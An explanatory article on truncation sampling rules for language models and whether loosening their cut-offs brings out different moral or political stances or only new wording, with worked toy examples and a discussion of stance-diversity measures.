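# Truncation sampling and whether it changes a language model's stances or only its wording

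## How a language model draws its words, and the question about stances

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A much simpler program, the sampler, writes an answer by drawing one piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the passage and running the model again. Truncation sampling methods remove the least likely pieces before each draw. Developers adopted them to keep long texts coherent, and the common ones (top-k, nucleus, typical and min-p sampling) differ in where they place the cut-off. Removing possible words may also remove opinions the model could have expressed. Few experiments have directly tested whether a looser cut-off brings out different moral and political positions or mostly new phrasings of the same position.

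### Tokens, scores and probabilities

Tokens are words or parts of words. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin point out that English tokens mostly match whole words, while one German title of 12 words splits into 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens, and the model assigns each one a probability at every step.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token in two stages. First it computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. Then the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials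 are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and they sum to about 7.5, so the probability of "all" is 3.32 / 7.5, or about 0.44.

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between scores and sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 shrinks the gaps and flattens it. The ranking of the tokens never changes. For the toy vocabulary the effect looks like this:

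| Token | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In principle, greedy decoding returns the same string for the same prompt, although Google Cloud has warned Gemini users that a little variation can remain even at temperature 0.

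### Why one prompt yields many answers

A prompt sets the probabilities for the first token but leaves the rest of the answer open. The sampler draws again each time someone sends the prompt, and all later probabilities depend on which first token it draws. In the toy example at T = 1, two independent draws agree about one time in three (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). If ten consecutive positions were as open as that one, two answers would match word for word about once in 60,000 attempts. Matches are more likely in real text, where many positions have only one sensible continuation, but two long answers at ordinary temperatures will usually differ somewhere. A hundred different texts are therefore easy to get, and differences between them are weak evidence that they disagree.

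### Why samplers cut the unlikely tokens

Greedy decoding used to fail badly at open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the texts ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of at least two tokens that repeats three or more times at the end, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that the model gave to the next repetition. Beam search, which tracks many partial texts at once and looks for the most probable whole, also produced repetitive text. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again.

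Drawing from the full distribution nearly eliminated the loops (0.22%) but produced nonsense. The unicorns became "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a passage about stranded whales mentioned an invented animal, the "umidauda". Both failures also show up in perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 10 equally likely options. Under GPT-2 Large, greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, human text 12.38 and unrestricted samples 22.73, so human text was less predictable than greedy text but more predictable than unrestricted samples.

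Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability at a given step. Any one of these tokens is almost never drawn, but together they hold enough probability to matter over a long text. Suppose the bad part of the tail holds 2% of the probability at every step. A 200-token answer then has less than a 2% chance of containing no tokens from it (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018).

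In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) give a plausible reason why a good model leaves any probability on bad tokens. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. A model therefore scores best in training if it leaves a little probability on every token. The researchers describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a thin, almost uniform layer, and they see truncation as a way to remove that layer. They also used a far simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four, to show how one bad draw can ruin the text after it. Once the model drew a word from the uniform layer, the next context was one that had never appeared in the training data. Its later predictions were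 worthless, and the text became a string of unrelated words.

All truncation rules share one form. At each step the rule selects a candidate set, sets every other token to zero and rescales what is left:

P′(x) = P(x) / Z for each token x in the candidate set, and 0 for all others

Z is the total probability of the candidate set before rescaling. If a rule kept only "all" and "the" from the toy vocabulary at T = 1, Z would be 0.77 and the new probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.43. The odds between the two words would stay at four to three, whereas changing the temperature would alter them. Widening the threshold means changing the rule's setting so that it keeps more tokens.

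At ordinary settings, the tail seems to do less harm in newer models than it did in GPT-2. The best recent evidence concerns accuracy, not stances. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models (models anyone can download) on school mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. Vendors' default temperatures are mostly between 0.6 and 1.0. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 under plain sampling, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, mostly because their output ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer. The other seven lost at most 10 points.

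On each of the four fragile models included in the comparison, the best truncation rule largely reversed the collapse, bringing accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On six models that held steady, no rule beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, though with 50 questions per test a gain of up to 9 points remains possible. The models were small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters), and La Rosa did not test open-ended text. Still, if the tail is fairly harmless at default temperatures, a wider threshold does little damage there, and it makes sense to ask what benefits it has.

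### Base models and preference-tuned models

The answer may depend on how a developer trained the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns only to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A preference-tuned model has been through these later stages. For current systems, Jurafsky and Martin add a further stage of training on problems whose answers a program can check.

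A base model asked about the death penalty may continue the text as a forum argument, an editorial or an exam paper, since all of these follow such questions on the web. A preference-tuned model usually answers in the voice of a single assistant. Tuning causes this shift by changing the model's probabilities, before any sampler changes them.

### New wording or a new stance

Many people draw repeated samples because they want to see more than one viewpoint. Users press "regenerate" for another angle on a hard choice. Survey researchers ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the spread of the answers as a distribution of opinion. People who build preference datasets, the collections of compared answers used in preference tuning, need variety most, because their annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown.

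*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model hardly ever produces the religious reply, annotators don't get to choose it, and the dataset doesn't record the preference. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from 21 models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the range of values in the replies did not rise steadily with temperature. They did not vary a truncation threshold, but the result is a reason not to assume that more randomness in tokens means more variety in values.

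Developers who want more variety cannot always change the threshold. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the temperature and nucleus sampling settings from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives a similar instruction that also covers top-k. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that earlier model accepts only a temperature of exactly 1.0 and a nucleus setting of at least 0.99, which leaves almost no room to widen the range of words it can draw. Experiments that vary the threshold therefore have to use open-weight models or closed models that still accept the setting, and their results can be extended to the newest closed models only by inference.

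Two invented sets of answers to the question "Should the state execute murderers?" show what is at stake. The first set:

- "No. Courts make mistakes, and nobody can undo an execution."
- "I'd abolish it: you can release a wrongly convicted prisoner, but you can't revive one."
- "Since every justice system errs, governments shouldn't hold the power to kill."
- "Abolition seems wiser to me, given how many murder convictions have later collapsed."

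And the second:

- "The state should abolish the death penalty, because courts make mistakes."
- "The state should keep the death penalty, because some murders deserve it."
- "The state should keep the death penalty, but only for mass murder."
- "The state should let voters settle the death penalty by referendum."

A stance is the position an answer takes on a contested question, one that someone else could oppose. The first set has wording-level diversity because its answers share hardly any phrases, but they all take the same stance. The second set is monotonous because every answer begins with "The state should", and a program that counted distinct words would rank it below the first. But the second set has stance-level diversity because it includes answers both for and against executions.

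The hypothesis is that a looser cut-off mostly adds variety in wording. Any position can be phrased in thousands of ways, and at most steps the tokens just below the cut-off are alternatives such as "reject" or "object to" where the model would usually have written "oppose". If preference tuning has left the opposite position with almost no probability, or if an earlier sentence has already committed the answer to one side, the extra tokens can change only the style.

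The rival hypothesis is that ordinary settings hide useful stances that fall just below the usual cut-off. Hewitt and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-2 that lends this some support, though in names and stock phrases rather than moral questions. For a document that begins with "Donald", the model gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps the smallest set of top tokens that reaches 95%, so it removed every other continuation. After "My name", it removed "was" in the same way because "is" was so probable. This setting can remove a token with a probability of nearly 5%, which is high for a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

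Suppose a model is stating an opinion and, after the word "I", gives "oppose" a probability of 0.96, "support" 0.03 and everything else 0.01. At a nucleus setting of 0.95, no answer that reaches this point continues with "support", however many a researcher draws. At 0.99, about six in 200 do. The disagreement between the two hypotheses is thus largely about how probable minority positions are in real models. They may have a few per cent on a single decisive token, where a modest change of setting would admit them, or so little that the same change would admit only synonyms.

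Both hypotheses predict more varied wording, so counting distinct words or sentences cannot show which is right. A fair test has to count the distinct positions in answers drawn from the same model and prompt under a tighter and a looser threshold. It also has to count garbled answers separately, because they can be mistaken for unusual opinions.

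## What top-k, nucleus, typical and min-p sampling keep and discard

What counts as a looser threshold depends on the rule. Top-k sampling counts tokens, nucleus sampling adds up their probabilities, min-p sampling compares each token with the likeliest one, and locally typical sampling favours tokens that are about as surprising as the average draw. To compare them, suppose that a model has written "I think the death penalty is" and gives the next token these probabilities at a temperature of 1:

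| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| wrong | 0.60 |
| unjustified | 0.22 |
| never | 0.09 |
| justified | 0.05 |
| sometimes | 0.02 |
| 2,000 junk tokens | 0.00001 each, 0.02 in total |

The junk tokens are fragments that make no sense at this point in the text, such as half a word from another language. Each one is 2,000 times less likely than "sometimes", but together they have the same probability as "sometimes". The example treats every word as a single token, though a real model might split "unjustified" into pieces.

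### Rank: top-k sampling

Top-k sampling sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the first k. With C for the candidate set:

C = the k tokens with the highest P(x)

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin introduced top-k sampling in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), using k = 10 to generate 150-word stories. They used it because beam search produced short, generic stories, and sampling from the whole vocabulary risked picking words that spoiled the text.

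In the death-penalty example, k = 3 keeps "wrong", "unjustified" and "never". Their probabilities sum to 0.91, so rescaling raises "wrong" from 0.60 to 0.66. At k = 4, "justified" is also kept, with a rescaled probability of 0.05 / 0.96, or about 5.2%. At k = 50, the rule keeps all five words and 45 junk tokens. This does little harm at a single step, because only about one draw in 2,200 lands on junk.

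Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that a fixed k works badly at some steps. After "The governor's name was", a model might give 100 surnames a probability of 0.01 each, and k = 3 would discard 97 good ones. After "the United States of", it might give "America" a probability of 0.99 and spread the rest over junk tokens, and k = 3 would keep two of them. Raising k would keep more good surnames in the first case but more junk in the second.

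### Cumulative probability: nucleus sampling

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, was Holtzman and colleagues' answer to this problem. It goes down the sorted list and stops as soon as the probabilities add up to p:

C = the smallest set of tokens for which Σ P(x) ≥ p

With nucleus sampling, the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. At p = 0.9, it keeps 90 of the 100 surnames at one step but only "America" at the other. In practice, the set tended to hold between one and a thousand tokens.

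In the death-penalty example, the running totals are 0.60, 0.82, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98. Setting p to 0.9 therefore keeps the same three words as k = 3, and 0.95 adds "justified" at 5.2%, as k = 4 does. Any p above 0.96 also admits "sometimes". The remaining tokens are junk, each so improbable that raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 1,000 of them, which takes the candidate set from 5 tokens to 1,005.

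Nucleus sampling also discards tokens that have nothing wrong with them. If 100 surnames are equally probable and p = 0.9, it keeps 90 and cuts ten, and the choice of which ten is arbitrary. In GPT-2, it likewise removed acceptable words after "Donald" and "My name".

### Entropy: locally typical sampling and related rules

Several rules set their cut-off by how uncertain the model is. The surprisal of a token is −ln P(x), which is near zero for a token the model expects and large for an unlikely one. Entropy is the average surprisal over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

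H = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

In the death-penalty example, the entropy is about 1.31 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the same as for a choice among 3.7 equally likely tokens.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, motivate their rule with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has only about 60. They argue that human text is typical in a similar sense, because people avoid words that are too predictable or too surprising for the context. In human-written text from three tasks, they found that the surprisal of words under a trained model clustered around the entropy of the model's next-word distribution.

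Locally typical sampling therefore sorts the tokens by the distance |−ln P(x) − H|, smallest first, and takes them in that order until their probabilities add up to a setting τ. In the death-penalty example the order is:

| Token | Surprisal | Distance from 1.31 | Running total of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unjustified | 1.51 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| wrong | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| never | 2.41 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
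| justified | 3.00 | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| sometimes | 3.91 | 2.60 | 0.98 |
| each junk token | 11.51 | 10.20 | up to 1.00 |

At τ = 0.9, typical sampling keeps the same three words as nucleus sampling. At τ = 0.2, it keeps only "unjustified" and drops "wrong", the most likely token, because "wrong" is too predictable. Meister and colleagues used τ values of 0.2 and 0.95 in their story experiments. Hewitt and colleagues object that a rule should not cut the most probable words. In an experiment on opinions, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.9 first brings back the majority answer, so a larger candidate set does not always mean more unusual words. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, typical and nucleus sampling keep the same set.

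Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta-sampling, which cuts a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and for that step:

C = all tokens with P(x) > η, where η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−H))

A simpler version, epsilon-sampling, drops the entropy term and keeps every token with a probability above a fixed ε. A fixed threshold works poorly after a word such as "The", where nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand continuations and ε would have to be impractically small to match it. The entropy term lowers the threshold when many words could come next. With ε = 0.0009, a value the researchers suggest for intuition, the term takes effect only when the entropy exceeds 3.5 nats, or about 33 equally likely options. The entropy at the death-penalty step is far lower, so the threshold stays at 0.0009 and the rule keeps all five words and no junk.

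P-less sampling has no setting at all. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, use the probability that two independent draws would give the same token:

C = all tokens with P(x) ≥ Σ P(x)², summed over the whole vocabulary

The negative logarithm of this threshold is called collision entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy. The threshold falls as the distribution spreads out, so more tokens are kept when many continuations are plausible. In the example the threshold is 0.42, and only "wrong" reaches it. A relaxed version is meant for users who want more diversity, but with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens its threshold is almost the same.

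*Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) limits the entropy of the candidate set. Top-H adds tokens from most to least probable and stops before the entropy of the rescaled set would exceed a fraction α of the full distribution's entropy. With the paper's α of 0.4, the limit in the example is 0.53. "Wrong" alone has an entropy of zero, but adding "unjustified" raises it to 0.58, so the rule again keeps only "wrong". Letting in "justified" would take an α of about 0.77.

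### The top token's probability: min-p sampling

Min-p sampling sets the bar at a fraction m of the highest probability at that step:

C = all tokens with P(x) ≥ m × P_max

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and recommends an m between 0.05 and 0.1. Smaller values keep more tokens. In the death-penalty example, m = 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.06 and keeps the first three words. Lowering m to 0.05 reduces the cutoff to 0.03 and adds "justified", at 5.2%, and lowering it to 0.02 adds "sometimes". The junk would stay out until m fell below 0.00002, though only because the invented numbers leave such a wide gap between the last sensible word and the first fragment. Min-p also handles the two awkward steps well, keeping all 100 surnames in one and only "America" in the other.

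Min-p's weakness is that its threshold depends only on the probability of the top token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that two steps with the same top probability get the same threshold, however different they are otherwise. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.60 at both steps. At one step, eight sensible words have 0.05 each, and at the other, 4,000 fragments have 0.0001 each. With m = 0.1, the threshold is 0.06 at both steps, so min-p keeps only the top token. It correctly discards the fragments but also discards the eight sensible words.

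The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so at a temperature of 1 min-p keeps every token whose logit is within ln(1/m) of the highest. That distance is 2.3 for m = 0.1 and 3.0 for m = 0.05. The logit of "justified" is 2.5 below that of "wrong", so min-p cuts "justified" at m = 0.1 and keeps it at m = 0.05. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, conclude that min-p is less adaptive than its inventors suggest, because the distance is the same at every step.

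### The shape of the logits: top-nσ and Min-k

Tang and colleagues let that distance vary. When they plotted the logits of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, most of the vocabulary formed a bell curve of irrelevant tokens, and a few candidates stood far above it. Top-nσ measures down from the highest logit in standard deviations:

C = all tokens with u ≥ u_max − nσ

Here u is a token's logit and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that step. The researchers recommend n = 1. At a temperature of 1, the rule keeps the same tokens as min-p with m = exp(−nσ), so m changes from step to step. The example's σ is unrealistically small because the invented junk tokens all share one logit. With σ = 1.9, which the researchers use as a typical value, m would be 0.15 and the probability threshold would be 0.0897. "Never", at 0.09, would barely be kept, while "Justified"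 would need a σ of at least about 2.5.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that thousands of irrelevant tokens determine σ, while the decision concerns a handful at the top. Their rule looks for the steepest fall in the sorted logits and gives more weight to falls near the top:

wᵢ = (uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁) / (u_max − u_min) × 1/i

The rule keeps the first i tokens, where i is the position with the largest wᵢ, and has a fallback for steps where the logits are nearly flat. In the example, the logit falls by 1.0 from "wrong" to "unjustified", which is divided by 1. It falls by 7.6 from "sometimes" to the junk, which is divided by 5 because the fall comes after the fifth token, giving about 1.5. Dividing by the full range of logits scales every fall equally, so it doesn't change which is largest. The rule therefore keeps all five words. If the last fall had been less than 5, it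 would have kept only "wrong".

The results for the example are as follows, at a temperature of 1 and with σ = 1.9 for top-nσ:

| Rule and setting | Tokens kept | Probability of "justified" |
|---|---|---|
| P-less; Top-H 0.4 | wrong | 0 |
| Typical 0.2 | unjustified | 0 |
| Top-k 3; top-p 0.9; min-p 0.1; typical 0.9; top-nσ 1 | wrong, unjustified, never | 0 |
| Top-k 4; top-p 0.95; min-p 0.05; typical 0.95 | the same and justified | 5.2% |
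| Min-p 0.02; eta 0.0009; Min-k | all five words | 5.1% |
| Top-k 50 | all five words, 45 junk tokens | 5.1% |
| Top-p 0.99 | all five words, 1,000 junk tokens | 5.1% |

Truncation rules based on different ideas often keep the same tokens, so replacing nucleus sampling with min-p in an experiment may change nothing at many steps. The effect depends at least as much on the settings as on the choice of rule.

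### Temperature before or after the cut

A sampler can apply temperature first and truncate the reshaped distribution, or truncate first and apply temperature only to the remaining tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used software packages for running open-weight models, apply temperature first by default. A fourth, llama.cpp, truncates first. The blog post *Sampling args in llama-server* lists llama.cpp's default order, with temperature last, after top-nσ, top-k, typical, top-p and min-p.

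The order in which temperature and truncation are applied can decide whether a minority word survives, even at common settings. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, applying temperature first raises "wrong" to 0.75. The three most likely words then hold 0.97 of the probability, so top-p discards "justified". If truncation comes first, "justified" passes the cut with its original probability of 0.05, which temperature then lowers to about 0.02. Two researchers could therefore report identical settings for the same model but apply the steps in different orders, and only one of them could ever see "justified" in the output.

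La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. But a model can lose a word it would rarely have used without becoming less accurate, so accuracy is weak evidence of whether a minority opinion has been lost.

The order of temperature and top-p matters much more at high temperatures. At a temperature of 2, the 2,000 junk tokens grow from 2% of the probability to 77%, because flattening the distribution favours unlikely tokens when there are many of them. If top-p 0.9 is applied after temperature, it keeps 1,740 of the junk tokens, and about three draws in four are junk. If top-p is applied first, it keeps only "wrong", "unjustified" and "never", so "justified" can't be sampled at any temperature. Temperature then only evens out the probabilities of the three remaining tokens, to about 50%,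 30% and 19%.

Not every rule reacts so strongly. The table shows how many tokens each one keeps in the example when temperature comes first:

| Rule and setting | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Top-nσ 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Min-k | 5 | 5 |
| P-less | 1 | 5 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | about 160 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 3 | 1,745 |
| Typical 0.9 | 3 | 2,004 (all but "wrong") |
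| Eta 0.0009 | 5 | 2,005 (everything) |

Top-k, top-nσ and Min-k keep the same tokens at any temperature. Top-k depends only on the ranking, which temperature doesn't change. Tang and colleagues proved the result for top-nσ, where dividing every logit by T also divides the standard deviation and each logit's distance from the top by T. Ding and colleagues have a similar proof for Min-k, where T cancels because the rule divides each drop in the logits by their full range. Temperature still changes the probabilities of the tokens that are kept. With top-k 4, the probability of "justified" rises from 5.2% at a temperature of 1 to 12.7% at 2.

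La Rosa also describes P-less, mistakenly, as unaffected by temperature. Tan and colleagues compute the threshold after applying temperature, so it changes with the distribution. In the example, the threshold drops from 0.42 to 0.015, low enough to keep all five words. Roush and colleagues also saw the P-less set grow in real models, though far less than the nucleus, whose median size rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000.

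Applying temperature before min-p raises the ratio P(x) / P_max to the power 1/T, so a min-p of m at temperature T keeps the same tokens as a min-p of mᵀ at temperature 1. A min-p of 0.1 at temperature 2, for example, keeps what 0.01 would keep at temperature 1. Nguyen and colleagues show why min-p still handles high temperatures better than top-p. In their example, a model continues an unfinished definition of a rainbow and gives the next word, "light", a probability of 98.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 cuts that to 34.4%. Min-p still keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also keeps "water", "sunshine" and "moisture".

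Typical sampling does worst on the example. At a temperature of 2, the junk tokens raise the entropy to 6.7 nats, and their surprisal of 7.9 nats is now closer to that value than the surprisal of any real word. The rule therefore adds all the junk tokens first and reaches its probability target before it gets to "wrong", so it discards that word.

Temperature experiments are harder to interpret when the software applies temperature before truncation. Raising the temperature then also lets more tokens through top-p or min-p, even though the top-p or min-p setting stays the same. If new opinions appear, either change could be responsible. Roush and colleagues separated the two in some of their tests by choosing the candidate set at a temperature of 1 and raising the temperature only when sampling from that set.

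A related problem is that relaxing one rule leaves any others in force. In llama.cpp, the default sequence combines top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05, and a token has to pass all three. If someone set top-p to 1 to get more varied opinions, "sometimes" in the example would still be excluded, because its probability of 0.02 is below the min-p threshold of 0.03.

### Why no rule takes account of meaning

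These formulas use only the probabilities of tokens, not their meanings. If "justified" and "unjustified" swapped probabilities, top-p 0.9 would keep "justified", the word in favour of executions, at 24% and discard "unjustified". The candidate set would stay the same size. Which side of an argument truncation favours therefore depends entirely on which side the model had already made less likely.

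For the same reason, no rule can distinguish an unpopular opinion from a mistake. If one of the fragments had a probability of 0.06, top-k sampling with k = 4 would keep it and drop "justified". Some rules exclude junk better than others, but only to the extent that junk is less probable than sensible words.

Several tokens in a candidate set can express the same opinion, so the size of the set doesn't show how many opinions remain. "Wrong" and "unjustified" both condemn the death penalty, and a rule that keeps both has preserved only a choice of words. Each rule also filters the next token without accounting for how the sentence will continue. "Never" will usually lead to "never justified", but it could also begin "never an easy choice, though some murderers deserve it". An answer can therefore support executions even if the rule removed "justified" at this step.

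## What counts as a different stance, and how to measure it

Truncation rules don't account for meaning, so counting the positions a model expresses requires reading its finished answers. A person or program must decide which answers disagree, and a formula then turns those decisions into a number. Several popular diversity measures instead compare only the answers' words or a rough proxy for their meaning.

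### Three levels of difference

Two answers differ in stance if nobody could sincerely give both as a complete answer to the same question. "Keep the death penalty" and "abolish it" differ in stance. So do "keep it" and "keep it only for mass murder", since someone with the narrower view would not execute a person for a single murder.

Answers that share a stance can still differ in their reasons or framing. One may reject executions because courts make mistakes, another because executions cost more than prison. These reasons are compatible, but each answer gives one that the other omits. Two answers differ only in wording if they make the same claims, as with "I oppose the death penalty" and "I'm against capital punishment".

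*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), a study of simulated surveys, applies a similar test to single sentences. It breaks each answer into statements that other people could agree or disagree with, and discards facts, practical advice and hedging. These opinions are smaller units than stances. Without special prompting, 20 answers to a question contained 338 opinions on average, or about 17 per answer. Many of them are reasons, such as the claim that people often mistake assertiveness for aggression, so the variety of opinions can grow while every answer keeps the same verdict.

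Which differences count also depends on the purpose of the study. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context. Researchers can address this by scoring each level separately. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, compares model-written comments with real ones on their claims, types of argument and writing techniques. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measures framing, which covers the topics a model raises about an issue and how much weight it gives each.

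### Hard cases

Adding "not" can reverse a stance, as in "The state should execute murderers" and "The state should not execute murderers." But the word is an unreliable cue. "Executions are not right" and "Executions are wrong" express the same stance, though only one contains "not", and "The state should not only execute murderers but do it quickly" supports executions.

People can also reach the same verdict from different moral theories. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may oppose executions because they fail to deter murder, while someone with a duty-based view may oppose them because the state must never kill a defenceless person. The two agree that the state should not execute murderers, but they could well disagree about whether executions would be acceptable if they did prevent murders. Researchers therefore have to settle on the exact question before they count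 stances, and they have good reason to record people's reasons separately.

"It depends" may or may not express a stance. "It depends on whether the evidence leaves any doubt" is a conditional position that opponents of the death penalty reject, as do people who would execute on ordinary proof. "It depends on your values" takes no position. To tell the two kinds of answer apart, the coder can check whether the answer specifies a condition and the verdict that follows from it.

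Refusals take no position on the question, but dropping them can distort a comparison. Suppose that 100 responses under a tight threshold include 50 refusals, 45 answers against executions and 5 in favour, while 100 under a looser threshold include 20 refusals, 72 answers against and 8 in favour. Support for executions rises from 5% to 8% of all responses but stays at 10% of those that take a side. A reader needs both percentages to see that the looser threshold has reduced refusals without changing the balance of opinion.

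An answer that only lists arguments for and against has no stance. If a model gives this answer a hundred times, users see the same two viewpoints each time. Counting each viewpoint as a stance would make the samples look far more varied than they are. If an answer lists arguments but ends with a verdict, that verdict is its stance.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) has a model label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". "Both" suits a two-sided list, but "other" covers unrelated text as well as failures to answer. A truncation experiment needs separate labels for refusals, broken text and positions outside the yes-or-no frame, such as leaving the matter to a referendum, because any of these could make "other" more common under a looser threshold.

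### What the common measures register

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams in a set of answers that are unique:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Self-BLEU measures how much a set of answers repeat one another. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Each answer is scored against the others and the results are averaged, so a high value means low diversity. Both measures depend only on wording.

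Embedding measures aim at meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts on similar matters tend to get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n answers with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the mean similarity over all pairs is:

S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

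A lower S means a more diverse set. But S does not distinguish agreement from a shared topic. Two answers about executions are close together partly because both are about executions.

Entailment-based clustering comes closer to comparing claims. A classifier predicts whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go in the same cluster only if each entails the other. "End executions" and "abolish the death penalty" would share a cluster. "Executions are wrong because courts make mistakes" entails "executions are wrong", but not the reverse, so the rule separates these two answers even though they take the same stance. To count stances this way, a researcher would first have to reduce every answer to its verdict.

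A related approach, used by the benchmark NoveltyBench, is to train a classifier to judge whether two outputs are equivalent for practical purposes, then count the groups of equivalent outputs. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports that this classifier is 79% accurate, so a new measure that agrees with it may only show that two models agree.

The most direct method is to label stances. A human or model coder reads each answer and assigns it a position, either from a fixed list or from one that grows as new positions appear. Anyone can check a label against the text, which is harder to do with a cosine similarity score. But the number of different stances found depends on how finely the list divides positions.

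### Stance entropy and the effective number of stances

The stance probability P(s) is the total probability of all the answers that take stance s, for one model, prompt and sampler. A researcher estimates it by the share of sampled answers with that label. Stance entropy applies the entropy formula to stances instead of tokens:

H = −Σ P(s) ln P(s)

The effective number of stances is its exponential:

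N = exp(H)

N is 1 if every answer agrees and 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions. If 95% of answers oppose executions and 5% support them, H is about 0.20 and N about 1.22. So if changing the threshold let that 5% appear for the first time, N would rise by only 0.22, though the change would matter a good deal to a user who holds the minority view.

A more extreme version of the earlier invented answers about executing murderers shows how far the measures can diverge. The first set expresses one verdict in ten ways:

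- Abolish it.
- I oppose capital punishment.
- No, murderers belong in prison instead.
- Executions should end everywhere.
- We ought never to kill convicts.
- Absolutely not.
- Governments must stop hanging people.
- Life sentences are enough.
- My answer would be no.
- Scrap the death penalty.

The other set contains "The state should abolish the death penalty" five times and "The state should keep the death penalty" five times.

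| Measure | Ten phrasings of one verdict | Near-identical sentences, split 5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 41/42 = 0.98 | 7/70 = 0.10 |
| Distinct-2 | 32/32 = 1.00 | 8/60 = 0.13 |
| Self-BLEU (high means repetitive) | 0 | 1 |
| Stance entropy | 0 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of stances | 1 | 2 |

The n-gram measures again score the unanimous set as more diverse. Embedding similarity would probably give the same wrong ranking, since the sentences in the divided set differ in only one word out of seven.

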